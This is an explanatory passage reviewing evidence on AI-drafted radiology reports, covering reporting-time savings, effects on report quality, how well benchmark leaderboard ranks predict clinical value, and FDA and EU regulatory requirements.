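The largest study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), took place in routine care at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area. Northwestern built its own model and made the model's draft reports available in the software that radiologists already used. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 X-rays. The researchers compared these with the same number of earlier X-rays that the same radiologists had read without drafts.

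| Study | Type of scan | Without draft | With draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT | 573 s (median) | 435 s (median) | 24% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chest X-ray | 148 s | 121 s | 18% |
| Huang and colleagues, Northwestern | X-rays of all body parts | 189 s | 160 s | 16% |

All of the studies found that drafts saved time on average, but not for every reader. In the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, one reader's mean time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. At Northwestern, drafts saved 29 seconds, with a large margin of error of about 21 seconds either way. Radiologists there could also choose when to use a draft, so the comparison would overstate the benefit if they used drafts mainly for simple X-rays. A control group of radiologists who never used the drafts showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general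 speed-up is an unlikely explanation for the saving.

CT scans take longer to report, so drafts could save more time. Carey, in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, describes a follow-up by the Northwestern group, which found that efficiency improved by nearly a quarter across 52,230 CT studies. *NV-Reason-CT* reports a much larger gain, with average time falling from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. But a few radiologists reported those times themselves in a preliminary assessment, and the paper leaves accuracy and safety for separate study.

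The Northwestern results also cast doubt on wording as a measure of a draft's usefulness. Radiologists made about 31 changes per 100 words in a typical draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays, but the time saved did not differ detectably between the two groups. A draft that needs many changes can apparently still save time, perhaps because the radiologist keeps its structure and the normal findings.

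### Whether the final report gets better or worse

The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed. In the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, the final reports had about 8 clinically significant errors in 30 reads with drafts and about 11 in 29 reads without them. Chance could easily produce that gap. The drafts were also unusually good, because GPT-4 wrote them from the correct findings and half contained no planted errors. Four of the seven researchers were part-time employees of a company that makes radiology AI.

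Bai and colleagues found a small improvement in reports written with AI drafts. Senior evaluators gave these reports an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for reports written without drafts, and at least three experts preferred the AI-assisted report in 54.3% of cases. Different junior radiologists wrote the two reports on each patient, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

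At Northwestern, radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing whether the writer had used a draft and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones. These results are reassuring, but the correction counts can't include findings that everybody missed.

Researchers disagree about what it means when radiologists come to trust AI-drafted reports more. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* covers a 2025 study in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from a research model, KARA-CXR. Over time, they approved more drafts without changes. The study's team saw this as a sign of growing confidence and called for research on its effect on diagnosis. The radiologists may have learned which drafts they could trust, or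 they may have started checking less carefully. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some drafts and seeing whether radiologists also approve more of those over time.

How often radiologists overlook errors in AI drafts matters more than small differences in rank. On abnormal X-rays, 56.7% of MedVersa's drafts had a significant error, compared with 61.9% for MoERad-IU, which ranked 13th on those X-rays. If a radiologist overlooked 10% of these errors, counting at most one per draft, about 5.7% of the final reports would still contain one with MedVersa and 6.2% with MoERad-IU, a difference of half a percentage point. If the radiologist overlooked 15%, MedVersa's figure would rise to 8.5%.

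This leaves out the errors that a good draft prevents, such as a radiologist missing a nodule. These may well outweigh the errors that go unnoticed, but no study has yet measured both in routine care.

### Whether leaderboard place predicts results with clinicians

None of these studies gave radiologists drafts from systems with different leaderboard ranks and compared the final reports. The closest evidence comes from unedited drafts, and it suggests a weak connection between rank and report quality.

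MedVersa and MAIRA-2 tied in the ReXrank challenge, and the radiologists in the study by Lim and colleagues rated them almost equally. UniRG-CXR led ReXrank, and radiologists preferred it to three other models. In the ODIN 2026 dental contest, the surgeons' ranking matched the metric ranking for first place but not second. Each comparison involved only a few systems.

A good rank can still mislead, because metrics can put models in a sensible order without showing how far the best one is from a radiologist. When Bai and colleagues tested models on X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals, Janus-Pro-CXR ranked first on every automatic metric, and experts also preferred it to the two general models. But when the experts compared its reports with the published hospital reports, at least three of them preferred the model's version in only 15.3% of cases.

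A high rank can show more about clinical readiness when people do the ranking. In the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, run by the Mass General Brigham hospital group and the American College of Radiology, 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations of 117 cases, or about 24 per case. These figures come from *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), by Harrison.ai, a company whose system took part. Human ranking avoids the weaknesses of automatic metrics, but participants still judge the draft rather than the report that a radiologist signs.

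A direct test could use drafts from several ranked systems and repeat the design Wang and colleagues used to evaluate their CT model Astra. In that study, radiologists reported on the same 80 scans with and without Astra's drafts, two weeks apart, and two senior radiologists scored the results without knowing which was which. Differences in time would be fairly easy to measure, but differences in safety would be much harder. Researchers would need more than 30,000 reports per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the half-point gap in the example above.

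### What regulators require

Software that analyses an X-ray to help with a diagnosis is a medical device in both the United States and the European Union, and neither regulatory system requires it to have a leaderboard rank.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise the product before a company can sell it. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. Most radiology AI goes through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with no equivalent can use the De Novo process instead. The evidence usually includes tests of the software on its own and, for many products meant to help radiologists find disease, a reader study.

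The FDA authorises a product for a stated use, so clearance to flag a suspected pneumothorax doesn't cover drafting a full report. Software that only rewrites a radiologist's dictated findings as an Impression doesn't analyse the image and may fall outside the device rules. A "breakthrough device" designation gives a company faster contact with the FDA but not permission to sell the device.

In the European Union, software that provides information for diagnosis normally falls into class IIa under the Medical Device Regulation, or into class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For all of these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it can carry the CE mark. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation and keep monitoring the device after sale. A hospital may build and use its own device under lighter rules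 if it doesn't pass the device to others and no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for medical AI that a notified body must assess, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

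Most AI products that regulators have authorised do something narrower than drafting a report. Tanno and colleagues counted more than 200 FDA-approved AI products in 2023, nearly all of which classify or measure specific conditions. In October 2023 the FDA said it had not authorised any device that used generative AI. That statement is three years old, so a buyer should look up a product's current status and exact intended use in the FDA's public database.

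In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a class IIb CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. This division of work fits ReXrank's results, in which systems were much more reliable on normal X-rays, but the safety of such a product depends on how well it recognises abnormal ones.

### What leaderboards are good for

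Leaderboards do some jobs better than studies with clinicians, such as screening out weak systems with little effort. LLM-CXR came last on all eight metrics in the ReXrank challenge, so a hospital hardly needs radiologists to rate its reports before ruling it out. Lim and colleagues needed 8,604 ratings to compare six sources of reports on 478 patients. Rating all 24 ReXrank systems in the same way would have taken more than 34,000 ratings, and researchers would have to start again whenever a developer released a new version.

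Leaderboards also compare systems on the same cases with the same script, which companies' own tests rarely do. ReXrank's private test set was also far larger than most of the reader studies, which covered a few hundred cases or fewer. Its size helped reveal that MedVersa did badly at three hospitals and that every system struggled with abnormal X-rays. A company that tested only its own product would not have to publish either result. Kontogeorgis and colleagues similarly suggest using automatic metrics for large-scale screening and smaller sets of expert judgements to check that the metrics still reflect clinical quality.

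A hospital could use a leaderboard to make a shortlist and then test the shortlisted systems on its own X-rays. With 300 abnormal X-rays, it could estimate an error rate near 50% to within about six percentage points, enough to notice if a system performed much worse than its published results. It would need to deliberately include X-rays with dangerous but uncommon findings. Lim and colleagues had only nine patients with a pneumothorax, and MAIRA-2 reported five of them correctly, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 21% to 86%.

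The hospital could then run the system on live patients without showing its output to doctors. Northwestern did this for software that scanned the AI drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax in need of urgent attention. Over 11 weeks, the software screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax. One patient with a large pneumothorax had already gone home because the first reading had missed it. The software caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent alert. In the other nine, the AI draft had reported no significant pneumothorax, and the radiologists had described eight of those as small, suspected or uncertain. Nine wrong drafts among nearly 98,000 would barely change an average score.
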